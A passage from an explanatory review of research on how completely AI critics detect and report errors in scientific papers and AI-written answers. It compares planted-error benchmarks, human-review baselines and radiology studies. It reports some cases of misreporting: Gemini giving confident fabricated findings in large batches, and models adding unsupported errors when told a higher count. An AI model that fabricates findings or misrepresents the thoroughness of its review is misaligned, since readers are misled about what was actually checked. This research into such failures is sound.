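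| 'coarse with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20.7% | 26.3% | 19.6% | 40.0% | 16.0% |

OpenAIReview's advantage over zero-shot prompting is largest for experimental and claim errors, which a critic may be able to recognise only by remembering something from pages earlier. The running summary is there to help with exactly that. It makes almost no difference to surface errors, which GPT-5.5 missed more than half the time with either method. (The reasoning scores rest on few errors, because the researchers planted them only in proofs.)

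Some of OpenAIReview's advantage may come from writing more comments. When the researchers ran both systems on ordinary conference papers, GPT-5.5 averaged about 7 comments on the weaker papers with a single prompt and 22 with OpenAIReview.

The table makes 'coarse look worse than it should because the researchers didn't run it with GPT-5.5. When all three systems used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, recall was 55.8% for OpenAIReview, 31.0% for zero-shot prompting and 20.7% for 'coarse.

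That still leaves 'coarse behind a single prompt. The researchers think this is because 'coarse and Reviewer3 both try to pick out the most important problems and write only about five to ten comments on a paper. They warn that recall may not capture the full value of such a review. The benchmark's 3,365 errors are spread over 222 altered copies, or about 15 per copy. If each comment names one error, a critic that writes five comments can't have a recall above 33%, and one that writes ten can't get above 67%. An author might well prefer the ten most important comments to a list of 50, but leaving out the other 40 doesn't raise recall.

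But the limit doesn't fully explain the low scores. In Litvak's test, Reviewer3 wrote 12 or 13 findings per paper, enough to cover all ten planted errors, but caught an average of three. 'coarse also doesn't seem to have a fixed limit, since with the same DeepSeek model it averaged 18 comments on the conference papers.

### Pooling the findings

Different critics miss partly different errors, so combining them raises recall. In Litvak's experiment, the general-purpose models together caught 91 of the 100 errors, and adding the two commercial tools raised the total to 93. Other systems caught 22 of the 29 errors that the best single system missed. The most useful addition to GPT-5.5 was Refine.ink, a commercial tool that caught only 57 errors by itself but was especially good at finding problems of method, statistics and internal consistency. It cost about $50 per paper, compared with 30 cents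 for GPT-5.5. Running the same model three times found no additional errors.

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* reports a smaller gain. Six models, each running inside OpenAIReview, together found 83.3% of the planted errors, 11.7 percentage points more than GPT-5.5 found alone.

Litvak calls the models "surprisingly uncorrelated" in the errors they catch, but they overlap much more than they would by chance. If the six models had missed errors independently, the share that all six missed would be the product of their separate miss rates:

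0.284 × 0.319 × 0.474 × 0.442 × 0.546 × 0.670 ≈ 0.007

If the critics' misses were independent, together they would have missed less than 1% of the errors, but they missed 16.7%. By the same calculation, at least one of Litvak's 11 systems should have caught each error, but all 11 missed the same seven. Some errors are evidently hard for all the critics, which is also why capture-recapture tends to underestimate how many flaws remain.

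Some of the edits in that 16.7% may not be errors, and a good critic shouldn't report a harmless edit. Of the 40 edits that a researcher checked by hand, seven (17.5%) were unclear or not errors. That sample is too small to conclude much about the whole benchmark.

The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all deletions. One paper originally said whether the researchers had registered their plans in advance, and that they had reported every measure, manipulation and exclusion. Without those statements, a reader can't rule out that they tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked. Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would have raised this.

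Pooling also means a lot to read. The 11 systems produced 3,641 findings in total, or about 364 per paper, though many are presumably duplicates.

### Undetected or unreported

None of these experiments measured detection separately from reporting, so when a critic leaves out a planted error, we can't tell whether it missed the error or detected it and didn't report it.

Models may sometimes miss errors that they are able to detect. GPT-5 found 30.9% of the errors that it had planted for *FLAWS*, even though a fresh copy of GPT-5 had already looked for each of them and failed. The second attempt used a PDF instead of the source file, and Xi and colleagues scored it more leniently. Still, one failed attempt doesn't show that a model can't detect an error.

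Some omissions may come from the model's instructions. OpenAIReview prompts the model to be lenient with introductions, which often simplify things, and not to flag anything a reader in the field would immediately resolve. A model following these instructions could detect a planted error but leave it out, judging that the instructions exclude it.

Other findings can disappear after the model has written them down. OpenAIReview's last step merges duplicate comments and drops those that only restate standard conventions. With two of the cheaper models, this shortened the list by about 20% to 30%. The researchers used the list from before this step for their main results, so if the step removes any correct findings, users get lower recall than the published figure.

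A match doesn't always prove that the critic detected the error, either. *FLAWS* gives a critic credit for quoting the right passage, even if it misidentifies what is wrong there. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* is stricter because it also requires a judge model to agree that the critic's explanation identifies the planted error.

### Planted errors and natural errors

It isn't clear how well these scores would carry over to the errors scientists make by accident. Litvak spread the planted errors evenly across categories, but nobody knows how common each kind is in published papers. If the kinds that critics miss are the common ones, recall on accidental errors would be lower than 71%.

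Litvak considers using the critics' findings to estimate how common each kind of error is. If the critics catch only 10% of the planted errors in some category, for example, we could assume that real papers contain ten times as many such errors as the critics report. This doesn't work for errors that no critic catches, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero.

The two automated benchmarks are probably biased in opposite directions. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* warns that language models wrote and checked its errors, so these may be mistakes that language models easily notice, and measured recall may be too high. Xi and colleagues removed every error that the model planting it could find again, so their measured recall is too low for errors in general.

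Human reviewers also raise objections that don't fit any of the four categories in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*. When its researchers compared human and AI comments on 70 conference papers, people wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about a paper as a whole, such as complaints that the work wasn't new. A critic could find every flipped sign and broken proof in the benchmark without assessing whether the paper was worth writing.

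None of the three experiments measured false positives, so a critic could raise its score by reporting more problems. The public version of OpenAIReview gives a rough idea of how common false positives are. Users voted on 690 of its 27,587 comments and disliked 283 of them. A language model classified 109 of the disliked comments as false positives and another 49 as nitpicks. But users voted on only 2.5% of the comments, and they may have been more likely to vote on the ones that annoyed them.

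## Experiments that vary how noticeable a flaw is

Planted errors usually differ in several ways, so a list of the ones a critic missed doesn't show whether it tends to miss the less noticeable ones. A better test changes how noticeable a flaw is and keeps the rest of the document the same. A flaw can be more or less noticeable depending on its size, its location, what other flaws are nearby, and whether it is an error in the text or something missing from it. Radiologists have studied for decades how one abnormality in an image affects whether they notice another.

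### Satisfaction of search

A radiologist who finds one abnormality in an image becomes more likely to miss another. This effect is called satisfaction of search, because researchers in the 1960s assumed that radiologists who had found something felt satisfied and stopped looking. The standard test uses two copies of the same x-ray, one with an artificial nodule added. If radiologists report the original abnormality less often in the copy with the nodule, the nodule must be the cause.

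*From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* describes two other explanations. Finding one abnormality may prime readers to look for similar ones, or it may use up the attention and memory they need to recognise the next one. In one eye-tracking study that the review covers, readers had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they didn't report.

Some of the effect may come from reporting rather than detection. In the older x-ray studies, the extra abnormality reduced correct reports but left false alarms unchanged. In later studies both fell, which suggests readers had become more reluctant to report anything. Nobody knows why the pattern changed.

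In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect by hiding semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests. Each of the main scenes came in three versions, with an obvious face, a faint one or both. Sixty volunteers found the faint face 58% of the time when it was alone and 48% when the scene also had an obvious face. Among 18 radiologists, the rate fell from 69% to 50%.

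The volunteers also seemed to stop early. When they missed a faint face, they had searched for an average of 16.5 seconds if it was the only face, but 12.8 seconds if they had found an obvious one. People who searched longer after finding an obvious face tended to show a smaller effect. *How did I miss that?*, a paper on incidental findings in radiology, treats the early-stopping explanation as disproved, so that explanation is still disputed. Hollingworth and colleagues gave people about 30 seconds per image, and this time pressure may have encouraged them to stop early.

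It's easy to exaggerate the effect by counting only the scenes in which people found the obvious face first. This leaves out the faint faces that were easy enough to find first, so the remaining ones are harder than average. Hollingworth and colleagues corrected for this by calculating the detection rate they would expect if finding one face had no effect on finding the other:

expected rate = *p* × *q* ÷ (*p* × *q* + 1 − *p*)

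Here *p* is the detection rate for faint faces on their own, and *q* is the share of double finds in which the obvious face came first. With *p* = 0.58 and *q* = 0.88, the expected rate is about 0.55. The actual rate was 0.46, so the correction explains only a small part of the drop. A study of whether critics miss more flaws after reporting an obvious one would need the same correction.

Early stopping, unlike eye movement, could carry over to a language model, because the model writes its findings one after another and has to end the list somewhere.

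### More flaws in each document

If critics stop early, recall should fall as the number of flaws rises. Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single Bugs*, tested this with one, three, five or nine security flaws per program file. They told models to select from a list of 25 flaw types all those present in the file. In C files, the recall of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, fell from 94% with one flaw to 62% with three, 54% with five and 46% with nine.

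But the model kept reporting flaws after the first. Multiplying recall by the number of flaws shows that it correctly named about 1.9 types in the files with three, 2.7 in those with five and 4.2 in those with nine. The number it named grew more slowly than the number of flaws.

Something other than satisfaction of search may explain this. Another language model planted all of a file's flaws in a single rewrite, and when asked for nine, it may have failed to plant some and put others in less suitable places. In Python, Llama's recall rose from 51% with one flaw to 59% with nine. (Mistral's published results for Python are identical to its results for C, which is presumably a mistake.) The models are also old, and newer ones might do much better.

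Checking more documents at once can also lower recall. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) tested Gemini 3.0 Pro on 60 documents with 180 planted errors. The model found 50% of the errors when it read one document at a time, 60% in small batches and 2.8% in large ones. In the large batches it still produced confident findings, including a "telepathic squirrel" that didn't appear in any document. A reader could not have told from the review's length and tone that it had missed almost all the errors.

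The number of flaws a model lists can also depend on how many it is told to find. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, Yang (2026) gave six models essay passages with three to seven language errors and told them how many to find, sometimes overstating or understating the number by two. The GPT and Claude models listed 3.3 to 3.7 more errors on average when given the high number than when given the low one, which was four less. The two Gemini models' counts barely changed.

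The extra findings weren't necessarily real errors. GPT-4o found one of the four errors in one passage when it wasn't told how many there were. When told there were six, it repeated that finding and added five unsupported ones. Given a number that was too low, Claude Haiku 4.5 cut its list for another passage, which had four errors, from 11 to two. The length of a list therefore doesn't prove how many errors the model detected or how thoroughly it searched.

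### Subtle, clear and blatant errors

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted four types of errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, all newer than the models' training data. Citation errors misreport another paper, numerical errors make numbers inconsistent, and mathematical errors alter an equation. General errors range from typos to an abstract that contradicts the results.

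Each type of error had subtle, clear and blatant versions. A subtle numerical error changed 0.34 to 0.35 in an abstract, while a blatant one changed 14 dwarf galaxies to 140. A subtle citation error changed a quoted 14.3% to 16.5%, while a blatant one changed an upper limit to a lower limit.

Each paper had three altered copies. Each copy contained one error of each type, and across the three copies each type appeared once at every level. This gave 180 errors in the machine-learning papers and 177 in the astrophysics papers, because one astrophysics paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors. A panel of three judge models decided whether each review had identified each error. One of the researchers checked 132 of the panel's verdicts, all on one paper, and agreed with 127. In the other five, the panel had counted an error as identified when the researcher would not have.

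The table gives the percentage of errors that each system found, with astrophysics before the slash and machine learning after it. The short prompt was one sentence asking for a referee report, and the long one was almost 6,000 words of instructions on what to check. Skepthical is the researchers' own system, which combines several models with algebra software, code and a step that reads the cited papers. Claude Code is an agent that ran Claude Opus 4.7 and could use similar tools.

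| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 47 / 53 | 80 / 91 | 74 / 78 | 82 / 84 | 71 / 77 |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 18 / 58 | 80 / 91 | 76 / 91 | 73 / 84 | 61 / 81 |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 27 / 60 | 91 / 87 | 71 / 71 | 56 / 76 | 61 / 73 |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 22 / 29 | 80 / 80 | 74 / 78 | 67 / 69 | 60 / 64 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 21 / 58 | 79 / 84 | 55 / 78 | 58 / 69 | 53 / 72 |
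| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 9 / – | 53 / – | 50 / – | 51 / – | 41 / – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 11 / 27 | 58 / 58 | 45 / 62 | 36 / 58 | 37 / 51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 9 / 13 | 56 / 56 | 33 / 40 | 49 / 67 | 37 / 44 |
| Claude Code, short prompt | 9 / 16 | 42 / 42 | 19 / 24 | 44 / 56 | 29 / 34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 4 / 0 | 13 / 4 | 2 / 11 | 27 / 29 | 12 / 11 |

Two small open models trained for reviewing found less than 3% of the errors in either field.

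Skepthical's lead in astrophysics depends on the prompt given to competing systems. With a 471-word prompt that mostly named the kinds of error to look for, GPT-5.5 found 69% of the errors in astrophysics and 76% in machine learning, about the same as Skepthical. However, 17% of its criticisms of unaltered astrophysics papers were clearly false, compared with 3% for Skepthical.

Citation errors were hard to find partly because a critic often can't recognise them from the paper alone. In the astrophysics test, Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers but never did, while Skepthical has a step that requires it to read some of them. In machine learning, the other systems caught up with Skepthical, probably because the models already knew more of the literature and because general knowledge of the field could expose more of the errors.

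In astrophysics, Skepthical's citation and numerical checks missed errors mainly because the system never selected the affected statements for checking, which the radiologists would class as a failure to look. This analysis relies on a single pass by Claude, but it suggests that many of the errors went unreported because Skepthical had not detected them.

### How much subtlety matters

Most systems found more blatant errors than subtle ones, but the difference was often modest. This table gives the average percentage found, leaving out the two small open models.

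| Field and type | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics, citations | 9 | 13 | 24 |
| Astrophysics, numbers | 54 | 59 | 72 |
| Astrophysics, mathematics | 47 | 40 | 59 |
| Astrophysics, general | 54 | 41 | 69 |
| Machine learning, citations | 22 | 31 | 52 |
| Machine learning, numbers | 57 | 70 | 71 |
| Machine learning, mathematics | 55 | 59 | 64 |
| Machine learning, general | 71 | 45 | 81 |

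Systems caught blatant errors more often than subtle ones, by about 10 to 30 percentage points. With the same short prompt, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro differed by about 50 points in both fields. The strongest systems (Skepthical, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with the long prompt) caught 57% to 73% of the subtle errors, while the weakest missed most of the blatant ones. Subtlety therefore affects what a review will leave out, but the model that wrote the review is a better predictor.

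Some trends are uncertain because there were only 15 papers per field. The rise from subtle to blatant flaws was statistically significant for citations in both fields, but for numbers and mathematics only in machine learning.

General errors don't follow the scale, because the "subtle" ones were easier to find than the "clear" ones. A typical subtle error changed "effect" to "affect", which is less severe than a clear error, but a reader can spot it from one sentence. A clear one said that a quantity was the duration of the contracting phase, when elsewhere the paper says the expanding phase, so a critic has to compare two passages to notice it.

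The scale therefore mixes subtlety with severity. If a critic reports the typo and leaves out the contradiction, it could be failing to notice subtle flaws or failing to report serious ones, and the two failures suggest different remedies. *When Auditors Fabricate* reports a similar result from a smaller test. Gemini found 75% of absurd insertions but only 50% of typos and 50% of reversed meanings, although reversing a sentence's meaning usually does more harm than misspelling a word. The sample was too small to show that typos and reversals are equally hard to find.

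### Whether an obvious error hides a subtle one

Zubeldia and colleagues also checked for something like satisfaction of search. They assigned the levels of the four errors in each copy independently, so they could compare errors that had a blatant neighbour with errors that didn't. Systems found 47% of errors when the most severe neighbour was subtle, 50% when it was clear and 45% when it was blatant.

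The drop from 50% to 45% isn't statistically significant, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 11.8 points to a rise of 1.2, so it includes a fall as large as the ten points that Hollingworth and colleagues found in their volunteers. Every copy had four planted errors, so the comparison can't show what happens when an error is the only one planted in a copy. Testing this would require copies with a single error each, which the researchers decided were too expensive.

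None of these experiments settles whether language models show satisfaction of search. Pushkar and colleagues varied the number of flaws but didn't track the same flaw between a file where it appeared alone and one where it appeared with others. Zubeldia and colleagues changed which other flaws appeared alongside a given flaw, but never tested it alone. The test that radiologists use would be simple to copy. Researchers could plant a subtle error in two copies of a paper, add a blatant one to only one copy, and compare how often critics report the subtle error in each.

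Evidence like Shin's, that a narrow instruction makes models omit other dangers, doesn't fill this gap. *How did I miss that?* points out that satisfaction of search means missing something the reader is actually looking for.

### Position

A flaw can also be hard to notice because of where it is. *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization* (2025) found that models were less likely to detect security flaws in larger files or near the end of a file. Giving them smaller pieces of code raised recall by up to 95%, depending on the type of flaw. Splitting a file doesn't change how subtle or severe a flaw is, so much of the problem must have been the amount of surrounding code or the flaw's place in it. But a critic that sees one piece at a time can't recognise a flaw that depends on code in another piece.

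The Stanford Agentic Reviewer reads only the first 15 pages of a paper, and the papers in Zubeldia and colleagues' test were up to 19 pages long. The reviewer can't find an error after page 15, however blatant, unless the error also contradicts something earlier.

### Missing text

When a document leaves out something it needs, there may be no faulty sentence for a critic to notice. In Litvak's experiment, for example, every system missed the same seven deletions.

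Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, compared missing steps with other errors. They used explanations in which a model reasons step by step from a picture and a short text to a moral judgement. They removed a necessary step from some explanations and added either a contradiction or an invented detail to others. They then showed each of 800 people one explanation and asked whether it contained an error.

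People flagged 69% of the explanations with contradictions and 66% of those with invented details, but only 39% of those with a missing step. They also flagged 16% of the sound explanations, so they probably flagged even some of the 39% without noticing the missing step. People flagged fewer explanations when the wording was confident (41%) than when it was tentative (50%), and the difference was largest when a step was missing.

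All six AI models were worst at detecting missing steps. Depending on the model, they detected 30% to 68% of the missing steps, compared with 50% to 88% of the invented details and 70% to 94% of the contradictions. Some of the missing steps they failed to detect may not have been real flaws, because a reader can fill in an obvious premise without noticing that it's gone. Two human annotators confirmed that almost all the planted errors were present, but that doesn't show that each missing step mattered to the argument.

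Park and colleagues ran the check five times on each of 50 explanations per type of flaw. It caught the contradictions every time and the invented details 96% of the time, but the missing steps only 28% of the time. If every missing step had a 28% chance of being caught on each run, five independent runs would have caught about 81% of them at least once. The actual runs caught only 42%, so more than half of the missing steps probably had very little chance of being caught on any run.

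Changing the question made much more difference. A general question about errors caught 31% of the missing steps, and a question that listed the types of error caught 79%. Both wrongly flagged 20% of the sound explanations, so the improvement isn't just a greater readiness to say yes. The models could recognise most of the missing steps, but usually didn't report them unless the question mentioned that kind of error. (The paper gives conflicting accounts of which question produced its main results.)

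A question aimed specifically at missing steps caught 90% of the explanations that lacked one, but it also wrongly flagged half of the sound explanations. Suppose 20 out of 100 explanations lack a step and the rest are sound. The question that lists error types would flag about 16 explanations correctly and 16 wrongly, so about half of its warnings would be right. The question aimed at missing steps would flag 18 correctly and 40 wrongly, so fewer than a third of its warnings would be right.

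AbsenceBench also tests whether models can find missing text. According to Shin, researchers deliberately remove text and then ask the model directly about the removal. A good score would show that a model can detect missing text when asked, but Park and colleagues' results suggest that the same model might not mention it in an ordinary review.

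## Comparisons with errors that experts found in real papers

Researchers can also test critics on errors that scientists made by accident. These errors are more realistic than planted ones because nobody chose them for being easy to insert or check. They include weak designs and overstated conclusions as well as wrong numbers. But nobody has a full list of them, so researchers usually measure recall against the reports that human reviewers wrote before publication.

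### How experts rated the findings

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The journals had published the human reviewers' reports, and the papers' authors had posted their manuscripts before review, so AI critics could read the same versions as the human reviewers. Three AI critics, which ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, could also open the supplementary files and code. Each could write at most five findings per paper.

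Kim and colleagues split the human reports into findings too, which gave 2,960 in total. An expert in the paper's subfield judged first whether each finding was correct, then how significant it was, and then whether it came with enough evidence. A finding with the top rating on all three was "fully positive". The experts also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct | Fully positive | Number of fully positive ratings |
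|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% | 544 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% | 259 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% | 260 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% | 236 |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% | 244 |

GPT-5.2's findings were fully positive significantly more often than the top-rated human's. But percentages favour a reviewer who lists only a few findings. The human reviewers had no limit and wrote 8.8 findings each on average, compared with 4.2 for the critics. By the count in the last column, the best human reports contained more than twice as many fully positive findings as GPT-5.2's. (The counts include some findings twice, because two experts rated 27 of the papers, but this affects every row.)

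The experts' comments suggest why critics were wrong more often than the best people. In 37 comments, an expert complained that a critic had called something missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, criticised an air-quality study for not correcting a known bias in climate models, although the paper describes the correction and gives its equation. Another 54 comments were about the norms of a field. GPT-5.2 correctly objected that a particle-physics paper didn't publish enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. The expert replied that CERN keeps this information internal and doesn't expect authors to release it, so people may disagree about whether the omission is a flaw.

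AI critics also found problems in places where people rarely look. In 28 comments, experts praised the critics for reading the submitted code, and one expert admitted to not doing this regularly because it takes too long. A reference list made from human reports will probably contain few flaws of that kind.

### Reviewers rarely report the same flaws

Kim and colleagues then used GPT-5.4 to match findings from different reviewers of the same paper. Two findings matched if they were the same criticism of the same part of the paper. On this measure, 25.8% of one human reviewer's findings had a match in another's report. A single critic matched 27.1% of a human reviewer's findings, so it agreed with a person about as often as another person did. The three critics together matched 46.3%.

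Reviewers agreed more about which parts of a paper to criticise than about what was wrong with them. For 83.0% of the human findings, at least one of the three critics commented on the same part of the paper. For more than a third of all the human findings, at least one critic commented on the same part but none made the same criticism. A scoring method that checks only the location, as *FLAWS* does, would count many of these as found.

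The researchers used the judge's error rates to correct these percentages for its mistakes. In a test on 164 pairs of findings, the judge identified 87.1% of true matches and wrongly matched 3.2% of the other pairs. The researchers estimate that only 3.4% of the pairs from two human reviewers really match, so the judge would label about 6.1% of those pairs as matches, and about half of those labels would be wrong.

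The AI critics matched each other in 20.9% of pairs, far more often than people did, so a second critic adds less to a list of flaws than a second person would.

### A benchmark made from human reviews

Kim and colleagues turned 78 of the papers into a benchmark, PeerReview Bench. Each paper's reference list consists of the fully positive findings from its human reviewers. (The other four papers had none.) The lists have 1 to 36 entries, with a mean of 10 and a median of 8.

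Filtering by expert rating removes wrong and trivial complaints, but the filter is unreliable. When two experts rated the same complaint, they agreed on its significance only 59.9% of the time. Most of the papers had only one expert, so one person presumably decided which complaints to keep.

By default, a critic can report at most five findings per paper. If each finding matches one entry, this caps recall at 63% for a paper with 8 entries, 50% for one with 10 and 14% for one with 36. The benchmark averages recall over papers, and at least half of them have eight or more entries, so even a critic that scored 100% on all the others would average at most about 81%.

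The limit isn't quite strict. When several human reviewers raised the same concern, the researchers kept every copy on the list, so one finding can match two or three entries. However, critics usually wrote fewer than five findings.

| Critic | Limit | Average findings | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5 | 3.6 | 93.8% | 26.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15 | 7.4 | 95.5% | 42.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | 4.7 | 71.5% | 39.0% |
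| OpenAIReview with Claude Opus 4.7 | none | 18.6 | 57.6% | 41.0% |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | none | 11.1 | 59.8% | 45.4% |

Raising the limit on GPT-5.4's findings from 5 to 15 roughly doubled the number it reported and raised recall by 16 percentage points, with no loss of precision. So under the lower limit, GPT-5.4 left out flaws that it could find and describe. Because it stayed below the limit both times, the limit probably also works as a hint about how much to write, as the stated number of errors did in Yang's experiment. The benchmark can't show whether GPT-5.4 had already detected the extra flaws under the lower limit or searched harder because it could report more.

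Some of the increase may come from false matches, because the benchmark's recall formula doesn't correct for the judge's errors. If false matches are independent and as common as in the judge's test, an entry that the critic didn't report has about an 11% chance of being credited anyway when the critic writes 3.6 findings, and about a 21% chance when it writes 7.4. With a correction for this, recall would still rise, from roughly 20% to 31%.

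Writing more findings didn't always improve recall much. OpenAIReview with Claude Opus 4.7 wrote four times as many findings as the same model with a limit of five, but its recall was only two points higher. OpenAIReview checks a paper passage by passage, whereas human reviewers often object to the paper as a whole. It had beaten the other systems on planted errors, though with a different model, so a critic that does well on one kind of error list may do much worse on another.

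The precision figures come from an AI judge and look too high. GPT-5.2 has 88.9% precision on the benchmark, but human experts rated only 60.0% of its findings on nearly the same papers as fully positive. Kim and colleagues examined the mistakes of a GPT-5.4 judge and found that it too readily accepted findings written in confident technical language. Ten of the 13 findings it wrongly accepted as correct came from critics.

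### Pooling what people and critics found

If a list of flaws comes only from human reports, critics get no credit for finding flaws that people missed. *PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by pooling flaws from human reviews and from reviews by five AI systems built on small open models. The reviews covered 600 recent papers from three machine-learning conferences. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, extracted the claimed flaws, checked each against the paper and put the valid ones on a common list. It classified a flaw as critical if fixing it would take new experiments, a revised proof or a change to the main claims, and as minor if editing the text would fix it.

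| Reviewer | Recall, critical flaws | Recall, minor flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer2 | 64.4% | 47.0% |
| DeepReview | 34.9% | 23.1% |
| Human reviewers | 31.1% | 25.3% |
| TreeReview | 24.5% | 31.6% |
| CycleReviewer | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| SEA | 19.7% | 20.8% |

Reviewer2 found about twice as many of the critical flaws as the human reviewers. DeepReview also scored higher than the human reviewers on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant at any of the three conferences. TreeReview found more minor flaws and fewer critical ones than the human reviewers did, so it most resembles a critic that reports what is easy to notice. It devoted 26% of its supporting evidence to clarity and presentation, compared with 10% for the human reviewers.

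Part of Reviewer2's lead comes from pooling, which favours the critics that add most to the list. In one of the paper's case studies, about a paper on training methods, three human reviewers together reported 11 valid flaws and Reviewer2 also reported 11, but only two flaws appeared in both sets. The pooled list therefore has 20 flaws, and each side has a recall of 11/20, or 55%. If the list contained only the human findings, the same Reviewer2 review would have a recall of 2/11, or 18%.

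Capture-recapture gives 11 × 11 ÷ 2, or about 60 flaws in that paper, which would mean that both Reviewer2 and the people missed two-thirds of them. The estimate is very rough because it rests on an overlap of only two flaws. It is probably also too high, since Reviewer2 mostly checked equations and assumptions, while the people checked whether the evidence supported the claims.

A longer list of findings isn't always better, either. Reviewer2's valid findings on another paper included the lack of tests of its method on problems with thousands of variables and on nonlinear problems. A critic could make similar points about many papers without detecting anything wrong with them.

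The judge is another weak point. Fifteen senior researchers checked part of its work on 25 papers. They agreed with it 78.2% of the time about whether a flaw was valid, but much less about severity. When Phan and colleagues replaced the judge with a different model on 150 papers, Reviewer2's recall of critical flaws fell from 61.3% to 50.9%, though Reviewer2 still came first.

The share of findings that were invented flaws ranged from about 3.6% for Reviewer2 to 16.2% for CycleReviewer. Phan and colleagues report that all the invented flaws were minor and that no reviewer, human or AI, invented a critical one. But they told the judge to rate severity only for valid flaws, so it isn't clear how an invented flaw could have been recorded as critical. Critics do invent serious flaws. In the study of *Nature*-family papers, Gemini 3.0 Pro called one paper's method "mathematically impossible",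 and both experts rated the finding incorrect because the method already dealt with the problem.

Phan and colleagues also scored whether reviewers put critical flaws before minor ones. All the reviewers scored about 0.97 out of 1, but in the researchers' worked example, with two critical and two minor flaws, even the worst possible order would score 0.83. The scores are therefore weak evidence that critics rank severe flaws first. If critics do, a limit on length should cut mostly minor flaws.

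### Precision on real mistakes, recall on planted ones

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker for objective mistakes in published AI papers instead of using human reviews as a list of errors. These mistakes include wrong formulas, invalid proofs and tables that contradict the text. One copy of GPT-5 looks for mistakes, and a second checks each one and deletes those it classifies as false. The researchers told both copies to ignore matters of opinion, including novelty and the choice of experiments.

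To measure precision, the researchers themselves reviewed all 316 mistakes that the checker had flagged in 60 papers. They confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. Some of the false alarms came from converting the PDFs to text. In one case, the conversion dropped a square root and the checker flagged the resulting formula. The researchers chose only from papers in which the checker had flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake, so precision on other papers may differ.

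The researchers couldn't measure recall in the same way, because confirming 263 mistakes doesn't show how many others the 60 papers contain. So they took five of their own papers, made three altered copies of each and planted six mistakes in every copy. Over three runs, the checker found an average of 60.0% of the 90 planted mistakes. It found 66.7% of those in mathematics but only 53.8% of the wrong cross-references, which are usually less serious. The first copy of GPT-5 may have detected some of the other 40% before the second copy deleted them.

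Together, the two results allow a rough estimate by error seeding, which assumes that planted mistakes are as easy to find as natural ones. The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper in a sample of 2,500 papers. If 83.2% of those are real, and the real ones make up 60.0% of all objective mistakes, the average paper has about 6.5 objective mistakes (4.66 × 0.832 ÷ 0.600), and the checker misses about 2.6 of them.

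A critic can also report a flaw but understate its severity. The researchers considered 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes substantive, but the checker had labelled only 62 of those 86 as substantive. In one paper, the authors claimed that the product of two positive semidefinite matrices is always positive semidefinite, which is false. The checker labelled this mistake minor, but the human reviewer considered it substantive. Users shown only the findings labelled substantive would not see this mistake.

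### Whether human reviews are a fair standard

The obvious objection to PeerReview Bench is that it measures agreement with people, not completeness. Kim and colleagues partly accept this. In their conclusion, they argue against treating human reviews as an implicit gold standard and recommend judging both human and AI reviews by whether the findings are correct, significant and well supported. The benchmark measures precision that way, but its recall still depends on what the human reviewers happened to write.

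Their own data support the objection. About 26% of the critics' findings matched nothing in the human reports, and experts rated 48% of those fully positive. So roughly one in eight of the critics' findings was good but would not increase recall. The human reports are also far from complete, since two people reviewing the same paper mostly report different flaws.

Kim and colleagues defend keeping duplicates on the list by arguing that a concern two or three reviewers raise independently is probably important. Some evidence supports this. Experts gave the top rating for significance to 63.5% of the critics' correct findings that matched a human finding, and to 57.6% of those that didn't. But the difference is small, and reviewers may also raise the same flaw because it is easy to notice. Counting it two or three times would then give a critic extra credit for an easy finding.

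The reply also applies to only part of the list. If a human finding has a 25.8% chance of a match in each of two other reports, and the chances are independent, there is a 55% chance that neither report contains a match. For most entries, an expert's rating would then be the only evidence that they matter, with no agreement between reports to support it.

That rating is still a good reason to take the omissions seriously. If an expert has confirmed that a flaw is real and important, a critic that leaves it out has omitted something the authors needed to know, even if someone else noticed it first. Low recall against human reviews therefore shows that a critique is incomplete, provided the critic had room to report more. High recall is much weaker evidence that a critique is complete, because human reviewers miss errors too. For example, Bianchi and colleagues' checker found an error in a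 published paper on optimal control that invalidates three of its four main theoretical results. The paper had passed peer review, so its reviewers presumably missed the error, and a critic could have matched all their comments without mentioning it.

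## Benchmarks of how models criticise AI-written answers, including their own

Researchers also test critics on language models' answers to maths problems, exam questions and programming tasks. Unlike scientific papers, many of these answers have a result that an answer key or a program can check, so it is easy to find answers with at least one flaw. Listing all the flaws still takes a lot of work, and most benchmarks don't have a full list. A critic that names only one of an answer's five flaws can get full marks, a fifth of the marks or nothing, depending on the benchmark.

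### Verdicts

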